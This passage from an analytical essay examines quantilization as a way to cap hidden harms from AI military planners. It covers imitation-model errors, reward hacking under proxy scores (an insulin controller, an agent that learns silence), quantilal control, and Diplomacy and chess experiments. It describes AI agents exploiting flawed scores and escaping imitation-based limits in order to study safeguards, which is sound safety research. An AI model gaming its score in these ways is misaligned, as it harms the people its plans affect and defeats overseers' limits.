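The cap on the probability of choosing that plan is now r/q times the staff's rate, instead of 1/q times. With r at 50 and q at 0.1, the factor is 500. Suppose staffs write the power-station plan one time in a thousand, and the model writes it 5 percent of the time. A quantilizer drawing from real staff plans would choose it at most 1 percent of the time, but one drawing from the model could choose it half the time. In the earlier thousand-plan example, where the ruinous plan had a hidden cost of 5,000, the expected hidden cost would rise from 51 to about 2,500, exceeding the promised ceiling of 60.

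Choosing a larger q can't fix this. Even with q at 1, when the planner just copies the model, the costly plan is 50 times too likely. But if r were never above 2, the army could restore a tenfold ceiling by setting q at 0.2.

Only errors that make costly plans more likely weaken the ceiling. A model can write far too many harmless river crossings or too few power-station plans without raising the hidden cost. But if it sometimes writes a costly plan that staffs never would, r is infinite and there is no ceiling.

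Ordinary training does little to prevent large values of r. It rewards a model for giving high probability to what people wrote. A model that reserves 5 percent of its probability for a plan nobody writes makes every real plan 5 percent less likely. The training penalty is the same as for giving a single word in the plan a probability of 95 percent instead of 100 percent. A model can therefore score very well as an imitator and still be dangerous as a base distribution.

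### Why new situations are worse

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this problem is hardest to avoid in situations the imitator has not seen. They studied agents that seek a high score while staying within a fixed KL divergence of an imitation model. They describe quantilization as closely related, although their main theorem is not about it.

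The argument has four steps. First, a careful imitator in a new situation can't predict with certainty what people would do, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. Second, an agent that seeks a high score can exploit that probability. Third, strategies that get nearly the highest possible score tend to have short descriptions, such as "search for whatever scores best". Fourth, a careful imitator gives more weight to simple explanations, so it is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior.

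The proof starts with any description of how officers plan and an event that appears nowhere in their records, such as the first war in which every satellite fails. It then constructs a second description that matches the first until that event, after which it says officers choose whatever scores highest. Records from before the event fit both descriptions equally well, so they can't rule out the second. The second description is longer by a certain number of binary digits, and each extra digit halves its weight in the idealized imitator that Cohen and colleagues analyze. The imitator must therefore assign at least some fixed probability to officers choosing whatever scores highest once the satellites fail.

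Collecting more records helps very slowly. It rules out twins that switch at events that have already happened, but there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

For a quantilizer, the danger depends on q. If the twins are ten digits longer, the imitator gives maximizing a weight of about one in a thousand. A quantilizer could then choose it 1 percent of the time with q at 0.1, and almost every time with q at 0.001. If the twins are a hundred digits longer, the weight is too small to matter at either setting. Nobody knows how many digits longer they would be for a real language model, which is only loosely similar to the idealized imitator.

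In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. A language model, Mixtral, played the student and was also the imitator the agent had to stay close to. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of half the maximum. Another AI model compared the conversations and rated the imitator's teaching better than that of the agent with the loosest limit 89 percent of the time.

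Even the tighter of the two limits in this experiment let the agent settle on behavior that the imitator would produce only once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave that way. For a single choice, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 is much more tightly limited, because it can make any option at most ten times as likely as the imitator would. So the experiment supports the worry about imitators in general, but it is weak evidence that a mild quantilizer would fail the same way.

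### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps several descriptions of how people behave that are plausible given the records, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. This table applies the idea to four plans, with the highest-scoring plan first.

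| Course of action | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-station plan | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Night attack | 15% | 24% | 20.9% | 15% |
| Siege | 30% | 35% | 34% | 30% |
| Broad advance | 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.1% |

If one of the candidates describes the staff correctly, the lowest probability the candidates give a plan can't be higher than the staff's own. So r is at most 1 for every plan, and the original ceiling of 1/q applies again. With q at 0.1, a quantilizer using the last column would pick the power-station plan 1 percent of the time and the night attack 99 percent. Using candidate A alone, it would pick the power-station plan half the time. A quantilizer using the lowest probabilities needs a person only when they add up to less than q, because then there isn't enough probability to fill the top fraction.

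The planner would often have to stop when plans are detailed. Suppose a plan consists of 100 choices and the candidates agree on 99 percent of the probability at each one. Over the whole plan, they agree on about 37 percent, which is enough when q is 0.1. If they agree on only 95 percent at each choice, the total falls to about 0.6 percent and the planner has to stop.

The method also has no practical version yet. Cohen and colleagues say that the exact calculation is impossible and that finding a good approximation is an open problem. Several separately trained models might serve as the candidates, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The results of Solopova and colleagues add a reason for doubt, since their six models agreed with one another slightly more than with people,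 and the method will not request help when the models share a mistake.

### Partial fixes

An army could compare the model's plans with those of real staffs. If 60 college groups wrote 180 plans and the model wrote 180 for the same situation, an error like the one above would probably show up, because the model's set would contain about nine power-station plans and the students' set probably none. But suppose staffs write some ruinous plan once in 100,000 times and the model writes it once in 2,000. The r would still be 50, but there would be only a 9 percent chance that the model's 180 plans included an example. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 could choose such a plan one time in 200.

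For harms that reviewers can recognize, the army can check the model by reading a sample of its plans, without knowing r. As with staff plans, finding no ruinous plans in a sample of about 3,000 would be enough to keep the chance of a ruinous pick below 1 percent at q = 0.1. The model can write 3,000 plans quickly, but reviewers would need 500 hours to read them at ten minutes each.

Such checks could still be part of a safety case, a documented argument for a system's safety that others can audit. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) demands one before any wargame that uses language models informs military planning. It lists "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers, and a comparison with staff plans could also reveal that failure if officers regularly wrote kinds of plan that the model never did.

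Officers could also remove model plans that seem unlike anything a human staff would write, without having to identify the harm in them. Suppose they remove 90 percent of the power-station plans and no others. These plans then fall from 5 percent of the model's output to about 0.5 percent, and the maximum probability that a quantilizer with q at 0.1 chooses one falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. If officers also remove half of the ordinary plans, that maximum rises to 10 percent.

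Officers could check only the plan that the quantilizer picks and draw again if they reject it, which would be much less work than reading a thousand plans. With the same 90 percent success rate, the power-station plan would get through about 9 percent of the time. All these probabilities are well above the 1 percent maximum that real staff plans would have guaranteed. Officers may also do worse than 90 percent, because a language model is good at making an unusual plan sound like ordinary staff work.

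Finally, the system could hand planning back to the staff when the situation is unlike anything in its records. This would avoid using imitation where Cohen and colleagues expect it to be least reliable. But unfamiliar situations in war are often the most urgent, and people planning in a hurry for unfamiliar problems did badly in the DASH experiments. A headquarters that had come to rely on the model might also have fewer officers with recent practice in writing plans.

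## What happens to the limit over a campaign of many decisions?

Staff usually have to replan during a campaign because bridges fall, units arrive late, or the enemy does something unexpected. The ceiling of 1/q covers only a single draw, so if an AI strategist quantilizes each new decision separately, the hidden cost of the whole campaign can rise far above that ceiling.

### Two separate draws and one joint draw

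Taylor showed this with a simple game in which a player twice picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number each time. The base distribution makes every number equally likely, and q is one eighth.

A quantilizer that makes the two choices separately always picks two numbers above 0.875. One that treats the pair as a single choice picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. It can pick 0.6 and 0.95, which the first quantilizer could not pick.

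Suppose all the hidden cost lies in pairs where both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. The joint quantilizer produces one one time in 8, so it multiplies the expected cost by 8, as the guarantee allows. Quantilizing each choice separately produces such a pair every time and multiplies the expected cost by 64.

Over n separate choices, hidden cost can grow by a factor of (1/q)ⁿ. Even with q at 0.5, which discards only the worse half of the staff's options, the factor can reach 1,024 after ten decisions.

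An army could keep a tenfold ceiling for the whole campaign by using a larger q for each decision. The table shows the effect on the campaign's score, assuming that the decisions are independent, that staff scores for each decision are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the campaign's score is the average across decisions.

| Decisions | Multiplier with q = 0.5 each time | q per decision for a tenfold ceiling | Average score with that q | Average score with one joint draw at q = 0.1 |
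|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.32 | 84 | 85 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.79 | 60 | 66 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 0.98 | 51 | 55 |

The joint draw does better under the same ceiling, but both averages fall towards the staff's own average of 50 as the campaign gets longer. Staffs very rarely make a hundred excellent decisions in a row, so a planner that can make any campaign at most ten times more likely can't do so often either.

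### Harms that add up and harms that combine

The factor of 1,024 is a worst case. Suppose ten supply convoys drive through ten different villages, and each may hit someone. With q at 0.5, each convoy's expected casualties are at most twice what they would be under the staff's plans, so the expected total is also at most twice the staff's. If the hidden harm of a campaign is the sum of the harms from unconnected decisions, its expected value is at most 1/q times what it would be under the staff's plans, however many decisions there are.

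Some harms happen only when several decisions coincide. If a road collapses only when two particular convoys both use it, the multiplier for that harm can reach 4 when q is 1/2. A harm that depends on k independent decisions can grow by a factor of (1/q)ᵏ, so the number of decisions that must coincide matters more than the length of the campaign.

In a nuclear crisis that number may be large. Suppose an army is considering ten precautions, such as sending submarines to sea, dispersing bombers, canceling leave and moving leaders into bunkers. Each protects the army's own side and so raises the score. If staffs take each precaution half the time, independently of the others, they take all ten one time in 1,024. An AI strategist that quantilizes each decision separately at q = 0.5 takes all ten every time, which may look to the enemy like preparation for a first strike. If it quantilized the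 ten decisions jointly at the same q, it would take all ten only one time in 512.

Intelligence services look for such patterns. In the early 1980s the KGB told its officers in the West to watch for signs of a coming nuclear attack, including lights on late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood donation centers, neither of which would have meant much alone.

Real staffs would probably not treat the ten precautions as separate. An officer who knew that eight were already in force might hesitate over the ninth. If staffs in that position take the ninth precaution 5 percent of the time, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 takes it at most 10 percent of the time. But the base distribution includes this restraint only if the imitation model's input includes the other eight precautions, or the officers writing the options know about them. The restraint disappears if one office handles submarines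 and another handles leave, and the AI samples from each office's habits separately.

Taylor used a stranger example to show how much harm someone can miss by assuming additive costs. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution does each half the time. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1. After a million minutes, nearly two years, it runs the record as a program. If the trades happen to spell out the code of a hostile superintelligent AI, all of the harm comes from the sequence. But no trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so anyone who assumed additive costs would conclude that the trader was at most twice as costly as random trading.

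Taylor pointed out that quantilizing each trade separately would not produce that code, because the scores of individual trades have no connection with the program. The ten precautions are more worrying because each scores well by itself, so choosing by score assembles the dangerous combination even when no one is looking for it. Taylor left open whether a condition on costs could allow separate quantilization while excluding patterns like the trader's. A limit on how many decisions can combine to cause a harm would do this for independent decisions, but an army would struggle to justify any particular number for a war.

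### When one decision changes the next

The convoys were also a simple case because none of them affected the others. In most campaigns, each decision changes the situation in which the staff makes the next one. Small changes in behavior can then do a lot of damage, even if the total harm is just the sum of each day's harm.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a program that controls the insulin of a simulated diabetic patient. Its score puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less than a base program would. Each dose is close to normal, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

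They also prove that this can happen under a broad family of penalties on the difference between individual actions, including KL divergence. However strong the penalty, there is some case in which a program improves its penalized score but does worse than the base program by the true objective.

The proof relies on a change that the program can't undo, like breaking a truce. Suppose the staff's way of operating has a 1 percent chance of ending a truce on any given day, and the AI's has a 2 percent chance. The two are hard to tell apart on a single day. But if each day counts for 1 percent less than the day before, the share of time under truce is about a half with the staff's way and about a third with the AI's. With smaller daily chances and a longer campaign, the daily difference can shrink towards zero while the drop from a half to a third remains.

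An alternative is to limit how often the planner reaches each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with limiting actions in four simulations where the two limits differ, and limiting situations gave better results in all four. In the insulin simulation, where scores closer to zero are better, the base program scored −72.6 on the true objective and a program with no limit scored −599. With the best limit on actions, the program scored −73.4, slightly worse than the base program. With the best limit on situations, it scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a program trained on the true objective.

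The gain was smaller in a simulated pandemic, where limiting situations achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement and limiting actions achieved almost none. The experiments support limiting situations, but they do not test quantilization, because all of these limits penalized average differences from the base program.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to sequences of decisions in a similar way and called the result quantilal control. The model has a list of states, each a complete description of the situation. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and the reference policy is what the staff would do. Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later days counting for less. The AI picks the policy with the highest

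guaranteed worth = Σ Z_AI(s) R(s) − k × max [Z_AI(s) / Z_staff(s)].

R(s) is the score for a day in state s, and k is the average hidden cost of a day under the staff's policy. The last term uses the state whose share of time has grown by the largest ratio over its share under the staff's policy, because an imaginary opponent assigning the hidden costs would put them all there. For a single decision, that ratio is 1/q, and the formula becomes that of an ordinary quantilizer.

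Suppose that a calm day scores 20, a day of fighting scores 50, and a day with the enemy's nuclear forces on alert scores 100, because a frightened enemy gives up ground fastest. With k at 4, three policies compare like this:

| Policy | Calm | Fighting | Nuclear alert | Average score | Largest ratio | Guaranteed worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 80% | 18% | 2% | 27 | 1 | 23 |
| Moderate | 60% | 36% | 4% | 34 | 2 | 26 |
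| Bold | 60% | 25% | 15% | 39.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

The bold policy scores highest, but it has the worst guarantee because it spends 7.5 times as long as the staff would with the enemy on nuclear alert. The formula gives this result even though no one has marked alerts as dangerous, and it would give the same result for any other state where the AI spent 7.5 times as long as the staff.

Kosoy proved that if the weight of each later day shrinks by a constant factor, the best policy can be based on the current state alone, without the campaign's history. A computer can find this policy in time polynomial in the size of the model, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The policy usually has to be random, like a quantilizer's choice. But it doesn't, in general, amount to picking from a top fraction of states, because the AI has to pass through other states to reach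 the one it picks.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also plan against an imaginary opponent, which chooses the worst true objective that has a given correlation with the score in the states the reference policy visits. They report better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and note that the opponent can make the objective arbitrarily bad in states the reference policy never visits. In Kosoy's formula, the ratio for such a state is infinite, so the AI has to avoid every state the staff would never reach, including harmless ones.

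Limits of this kind can also rule out the improvements an army wants. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared three policies in each of four small computer games: a cautious reference, a good policy, and one that exploited a flaw in the score. They tested whether any strength of penalty on unusual situations would rank the good policy first. In nine of the 16 combinations of game, penalty and type of policy, no strength did so in any of the ten training runs.

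When the good policy is far from the reference, a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit may block the good policy too. An offer of peace talks in the second week of a war might be as unusual for a military staff as an attack on power stations. These penalties measured average differences, so a penalty on the largest ratio might have been better or worse at separating the good policy from the exploit.

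### What the formula would need to know about a war

Kosoy's results rest on three assumptions that fit war poorly: there are finitely many states, the AI knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and the hidden cost is a sum over the states the campaign passes through.

A hundred units that can each be in any of a hundred places give 10²⁰⁰ states, even without counting fuel or weather. An algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states would still take too long with that many. The army would have to group states into broad types, such as calm, fighting and alert, but states of the same type can differ in how much harm they involve. If 1 percent of the staff's fighting takes place near a nuclear power plant, the AI could move all of its fighting there without changing the share of days it spends fighting, and the formula would not detect the change.

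Nobody knows the probabilities either. An army can't know the chance that dispersing its bombers will put the enemy on alert, and may not be able to see whether the enemy is on alert. An enemy that adapts to the AI would also change the probabilities during the war. Kosoy listed unknown probabilities and hidden states as problems for future work.

Including a record of past decisions in each state makes the assumption of additive costs less of a problem. If the state records how many precautions are in force, "all ten" becomes a state that the staff rarely reaches, and the formula limits how much time the AI spends in it. But someone has to think of recording the precautions, just as someone has to think of adding water pumps to a score. The army could avoid relying on that foresight by recording everything. Each state would then be a complete history of the campaign, so the limit would be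 as strict as with a joint draw over all the decisions, and the gains in a long campaign would be just as small.

### A commander who picks a favorite

As with the three plans in the earlier example, letting a commander pick one of m quantilized plans can multiply the ceiling by m, to m/q. Each draw has at most a B(x)/q chance of being plan x, where B(x) is the chance that a staff writes it. The commander can pick x only if it is among the m draws, and the chance of that is at most m × B(x)/q.

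Only the plans that the commander likes best come close to this limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for a chooser who always takes the best of n draws. A plan with rank u, where 0 is the worst and 1 is the best, becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw. With three draws, the best plan becomes three times as likely, the middle one 0.75 times, and one with rank 0.25 about 0.19 times.

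A commander who likes bold plans will probably keep liking them throughout a campaign, and may choose the boldest of three at every decision. With q at 0.5, ten such choices have a ceiling of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, which offers no protection. If the commander instead chose once from three plans for the whole campaign, the ceiling would be 6.

Short lists may still help people decide well. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports that people make better decisions over a series of steps when an AI narrows their options at each one. But the paper measures those decisions by an explicit reward, so the benefit may not extend to harms that a reward leaves out.

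As with the screening of staff drafts, a veto lowers the expected hidden harm only if the rejected plans account for a disproportionate share of it. If the commander rejects a share v of the plans and these account for a share d of the expected hidden harm, that harm is multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − v). For example, if the commander rejects 20 percent of the plans and these account for 90 percent of the expected hidden harm, it falls to an eighth of its original level.

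A commander who reviews the ten precautions one at a time may have no reason to reject any of them. The veto is more useful if each request comes with a list of everything already in force and an estimate of how the combination would look to the enemy. The commander might then reject the sixth precaution, even though it is no more alarming on its own than the first.

### One plan with branches, or a new draw each time

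Military plans often include branches, which are alternatives prepared in advance for events such as the loss of a bridge. If the AI strategist draws one campaign plan with its branches, the ceiling for the whole campaign is 1/q, and it covers harms from combinations of decisions.

Staffs don't write complete plans. If each of ten decisions can turn out in two ways, a complete plan needs instructions for 1,023 situations, and a staff might prepare branches for five. A fixed plan can also be more dangerous than a flexible one. A staff that sees the enemy's nuclear forces go on alert can call off an attack, but a plan written a month earlier may have no branch for that. The limit would then be a multiple of the harm done by rigid plans, which may do much more harm than staffs that keep replanning.

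Drawing again whenever the situation changes uses the latest information, but each draw can multiply the hidden cost by another factor of 1/q. Errors in an imitation model compound in the same way. If the model makes a dangerous choice 1.5 times too likely at each of ten decisions, the full sequence of dangerous choices becomes about 58 times too likely, even when q is 1. The errors may also grow, because each selected move takes the campaign further from situations human staffs have faced.

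An army could compromise by setting a budget for the whole campaign. If the budget were a factor of 10, the army might draw the opening plan with q at 0.2, which uses a factor of 5. That leaves a factor of 2 for one later draw with q at 0.5, after which the AI would have to copy the staff. The budget would probably run out when the war was going badly, and the army would be under strong pressure to grant a new one.

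Another option is to quantilize the planners instead of the plans. Thirty staffs could rehearse the campaign in wargames, and the army could pick one at random from the ten with the best results. That staff would then run the war, replanning as often as it liked. Because q is one third here, any sequence of decisions would be at most three times as likely as if the army had picked at random from all thirty. This limit holds even if the wargames are unrealistic, because they affect only how good the chosen staff is.

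An AI version would fix in advance the random numbers that determine an imitation model's choices, so that each set of numbers defined one complete planner. If those planners differed only by luck, the gain over a long campaign would be as small as in the last column of the first table. Human staffs probably differ in skill as well, so picking among them could gain more. But a staff's bad habits would also last the whole war, and the army would be more likely to pick a staff whose habits raised its wargame scores by doing harm that the wargames didn't score.

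## How much planning quality would be given up?

A quantilizer's plans usually score lower than a maximizer's because the quantilizer can't choose a plan that no staff would write, and it doesn't always choose the best of the plans that staffs would write.

In the five-plan table for the border province, the best staff plan scored 45, and a quantilizer with q at 0.2 averaged about 41, so picking at random gave up about 4 points. A smaller q can recover those points. If a program that ignores human plans could invent one that scores 60, keeping to plans that staffs might write would give up another 15 points, whatever the value of q.

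Both losses are measured in score, which may differ from real value. The army loses something it would want if the invented plan earns its 60 points through a clever use of river ferries, but the limit is meant to give up those points if the plan earns them by destroying power stations.

Nobody appears to have measured how much quality real campaign plans would lose from choosing at random or from leaving out plans that people would never think of. The first loss is easy to calculate for any assumed spread of staff scores. The best evidence on the second comes from strategy games.

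### What a smaller q gains

Suppose the scores of staff plans follow a bell curve, with most near the average and few very high or very low. The standard deviation is the usual measure of their spread, and about two-thirds of plans score within one standard deviation of the average.

| q | Average gain over the staff, in standard deviations | Share of staff plans that score below that | Cost multiplier |
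|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 79% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 96% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 99.6% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 99.96% | 1,000 |

The gains in the second column come from a standard formula. If the cut lies z standard deviations above the staff's average,

average gain = e^(−z²/2) / (q√(2π)).

For q at 0.1, the cut is at 1.28 standard deviations and the formula gives 1.75.

The gain grows much more slowly than the cost multiplier. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 doubles the multiplier and adds 0.80 standard deviations to the gain. Lowering q from 0.002 to 0.001 also doubles the multiplier but adds only 0.20.

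A maximizer's returns diminish in the same way. The best of 1,000 staff plans is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so a quantilizer with q at 0.1 gets a little over half of the maximizer's gain. Searching a million staff plans would raise the maximizer's gain only to about 4.9 standard deviations.

### Balancing the gain against hidden cost

To choose q, an army has to compare the gain with the hidden cost the ceiling permits. Suppose the staff's plans have an average score of zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an average hidden cost of 1 point.

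| q | Average score | Worst expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the staff) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 14.0 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 100 | −73 |

The best setting is q at about 0.18, which guarantees just over 9 points. The lowest-scoring plan that the quantilizer keeps also scores just over 9 points, and the two scores always match at the best setting. If the next plan below the cut scores more than the current guarantee, adding it raises the guarantee, because it also spreads the possible harm over more plans. The army should therefore keep adding plans until the next one scores less than the guarantee. In the earlier example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cut and the guarantee were both 65.

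The loss in planning quality depends on the size of the hidden cost relative to the spread of scores. If the staff's average hidden cost were 0.1 instead of 1, the army should keep only the top 2.6 percent of plans. If it were 5, the army should keep the top 57 percent, and even then the guarantee would be slightly below zero.

If shared doctrine and training make all staffs write similar plans, the standard deviation might be 2 points instead of 10. The top tenth would then gain only 3.5 points, with up to 10 points of hidden cost, and the army would have a better guarantee by copying the staff. Quantilization is most useful where good staffs write much better plans than average staffs do.

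The −73 in the last row is the worst case. If hidden costs were unrelated to the score, the net value would be about 26.

### When a few plans are far better than the rest

Outstanding plans may be more common than a bell curve predicts. The next table uses a power law instead, in which plans become eight times rarer each time the score, counted from zero, doubles. The standard deviation is still 10 points, and gains are still measured from the staff's average.

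| q | Gain on the bell curve | Gain with the heavy tail | Guaranteed net value with the heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 14.0 | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 63.1 | −37 |

Discarding the worse half of the plans improves quality less than before, because a few excellent plans now account for most of the spread. Stricter selection improves it more than before, so the best q falls from about 0.18 to about 0.07.

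The loss compared with a maximizer also becomes much larger. The best of 1,000 plans now scores about 139 points above the staff's average, while the top tenth gains only 20 points, about a seventh as much. If a few brilliant plans are far better than the rest, quantilization gives up most of their value even when staffs do write them.

A heavy tail still doesn't justify an arbitrarily small q. The guarantee is equal to

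(the top fraction's contribution to the staff's average score − the staff's average hidden cost) / q.

For any spread of scores with a finite average, the top fraction contributes less to the staff's average as q shrinks, but in the worst case it still accounts for all of the hidden cost. With these numbers, the guarantee drops below zero once q is under about 0.05 for the bell curve or about 0.02 for the heavy tail.

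The more realistic curve depends partly on how the army defines its score. The border-province score starts at 100 and can only go down, so an unlimited tail is impossible. A score based on enemy losses per friendly loss has no such limit, since a plan with almost no expected friendly losses can score extremely high.

### When the forecast is wrong

A very high score may also come from a forecasting mistake. Suppose half of the variance in staff scores (the square of the standard deviation) reflects real differences between plans, and half is forecasting error that averages zero. If both follow bell curves, the real gains are on average half of those shown in the tables. The top tenth's gain falls from 17.5 points to about 8.8. The guarantee for the top fifth falls from 9 points to 2, and the guarantee for the top tenth becomes negative. The best q rises from 0.18 to about 0.31.

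An inaccurate score reduces the maximizer's gains too. Its best plan out of 1,000 appears to gain about 32 points but really gains 16. The quantilizer therefore gives up about 7 points by not always picking the top-scoring plan, instead of about 15.

More simulation can reduce some of this error. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargaming practitioner writes that AI makes it possible to run a scenario thousands of times while varying the starting conditions, the enemy's choices and the dice rolls. Averaging over many runs removes most of the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption that every run shares, such as that an enemy force always gives up when its fuel runs out. The practitioner also writes that AI can play a "decent (not perfect)" opposing side, so some wrong assumptions about the enemy are likely to remain.

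### Diplomacy with a penalty for unusual moves

Researchers can use strategy games to compare programs that stay close to human play with programs that don't. The most relevant experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and are evidence about war only by analogy. They penalized programs for departing from human play, using a measure based on KL divergence. Unlike quantilization, this penalty doesn't cap the probability of each choice. The programs' scores also left out no costs, since only winning mattered in the games, so the experiments are evidence about lost planning quality but not about hidden costs.

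Diplomacy is the game closest to a war among several states. Seven players each control a European power, and they all write their orders at the same time. A player wins by holding a majority of the 34 supply centers. Players nearly always need others' help to win, even in the version without conversation, where they can cooperate only through their units' moves.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built a method called piKL for this version. On each turn, an imitation model proposes up to 30 likely moves for each player. A second model, also trained on human games, estimates how well each combination of moves would turn out. The program then searches for the best strategy according to

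expected score − λ × KL divergence from the imitation model,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best solution gives each move x a chance proportional to B(x) × e^(S(x)/λ). Here B(x) is the imitation model's chance of making the move and S(x) is its expected score.

With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of that model. With a lighter penalty (λ at 0.001), it scored about 5 percent higher than search without a penalty and also predicted human moves better.

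In a separate test against a mixed group of programs, the program with the light penalty averaged 32.9 percent of the points, and a similar program without a penalty averaged 31.3 percent. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7, so chance could explain the difference. It is safer to conclude only that the light penalty did no harm.

The comparison also doesn't measure the first kind of loss. Both programs chose from the same likely human moves, so neither could make a move to which the imitation model gave a very low probability. The result shows how a light penalty affected the choice among likely human moves, but not how much a program could gain by considering other moves.

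The light penalty, with λ at 0.001, hardly limited the choice of moves. Suppose one move has an expected score 0.01 higher than another, on a scale where winning the whole game counts as 1. The formula then multiplies the imitation model's odds of choosing the better move over the other by about 22,000. With λ at 0.1, it multiplies them by only 1.1. The 1.4-fold improvement at λ = 0.1 is therefore better evidence of what an army could gain under a meaningful limit, though even that setting would make a move with a very large advantage far more likely.

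A quantilizer would also gain somewhat less than a planner held by a KL penalty to the same average departure from human plans. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from the staff. If the quality of the staff's plans follows a bell curve, the most a planner can gain at that divergence is √(2 × 2.3), or about 2.15 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer. The penalized planner gains the extra 0.4 by making the very best plans more than ten times as likely as they were under the staff. An army that wanted to cap every plan at ten times its likelihood under the staff would have to give up that extra gain.

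### Playing with people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament in which the next program in this line, Diplodocus, played against people. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one program. The humans knew that one player was an AI but not which one.

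Four programs played 50 games each. An equal share of the points would be about 14 percent. The ranks in the table are among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and are based on Elo, a rating that reflects results and the strength of the opposition.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
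| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull in part of its training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training against copies of an imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Three expert players then judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and each also named a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

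The averages have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly distinguish it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and it is consistent with tests against a mixed population of programs. When all used the same type of neural network, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 percent in those tests, and DORA averaged 13 percent.

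Starting from human play was not enough to produce this advantage. Another program started with the imitation model, then improved through self-play without a penalty, and averaged 15 percent in the same tests. Programs of this kind drifted away from human play as they trained.

Diplodocus used human data mostly to predict the other players, so its results don't show that a planner does better by staying close to human choices. During each turn's search, it modeled players as penalized for departing from human play, with penalty strengths (λ) from 0.0001 to 0.1. Except on the first turn, it then picked its own move using the weakest penalty, 0.0001, which left it almost free to pursue the score.

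An army could use human data in the same way, to predict what an ally will do when a bridge falls or how a neutral government will react to a blockade. A maximizer could use those predictions too. The Diplomacy results are good evidence that a planner needs to understand people, but only weak evidence that an army can limit the planner's own choices without losing planning quality.

### Chess, Go and the weakness of imitation

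Jacob and colleagues also tested chess and Go, where players have no partners. They gave imitation models a search that explored 50 possible continuations before each move. A setting controlled how strongly the search favored moves with high probability under the imitation model, which works much like a KL penalty.

With some settings, the search won more than 90 percent of games against the imitation model alone and also predicted human moves better than that model did. The largest gains in accuracy were small, from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for chess players rated 1900 to 1999 (strong amateurs) and from 57.8 to 58.5 percent for Go professionals. When the chess search gave too little weight to the imitation model, the search's accuracy fell to 52.4 percent, below that of the model alone.

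Search probably helps predict strong players' moves because those players look ahead, and an imitation model that picks a move at once can't fully copy their lookahead. Search may also help predict what a staff will recommend after wargaming its plans. A plan that a language model writes in a single pass could match the wording of staff plans but still have problems that wargaming would have revealed.

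The 90 percent figure should be interpreted carefully because the imitation models play worse than the people they imitate. Jacob and colleagues estimate that the strongest chess model is hundreds of rating points below the players whose games it learned from. Part of the improvement from search therefore only makes up for the skill lost in imitation.

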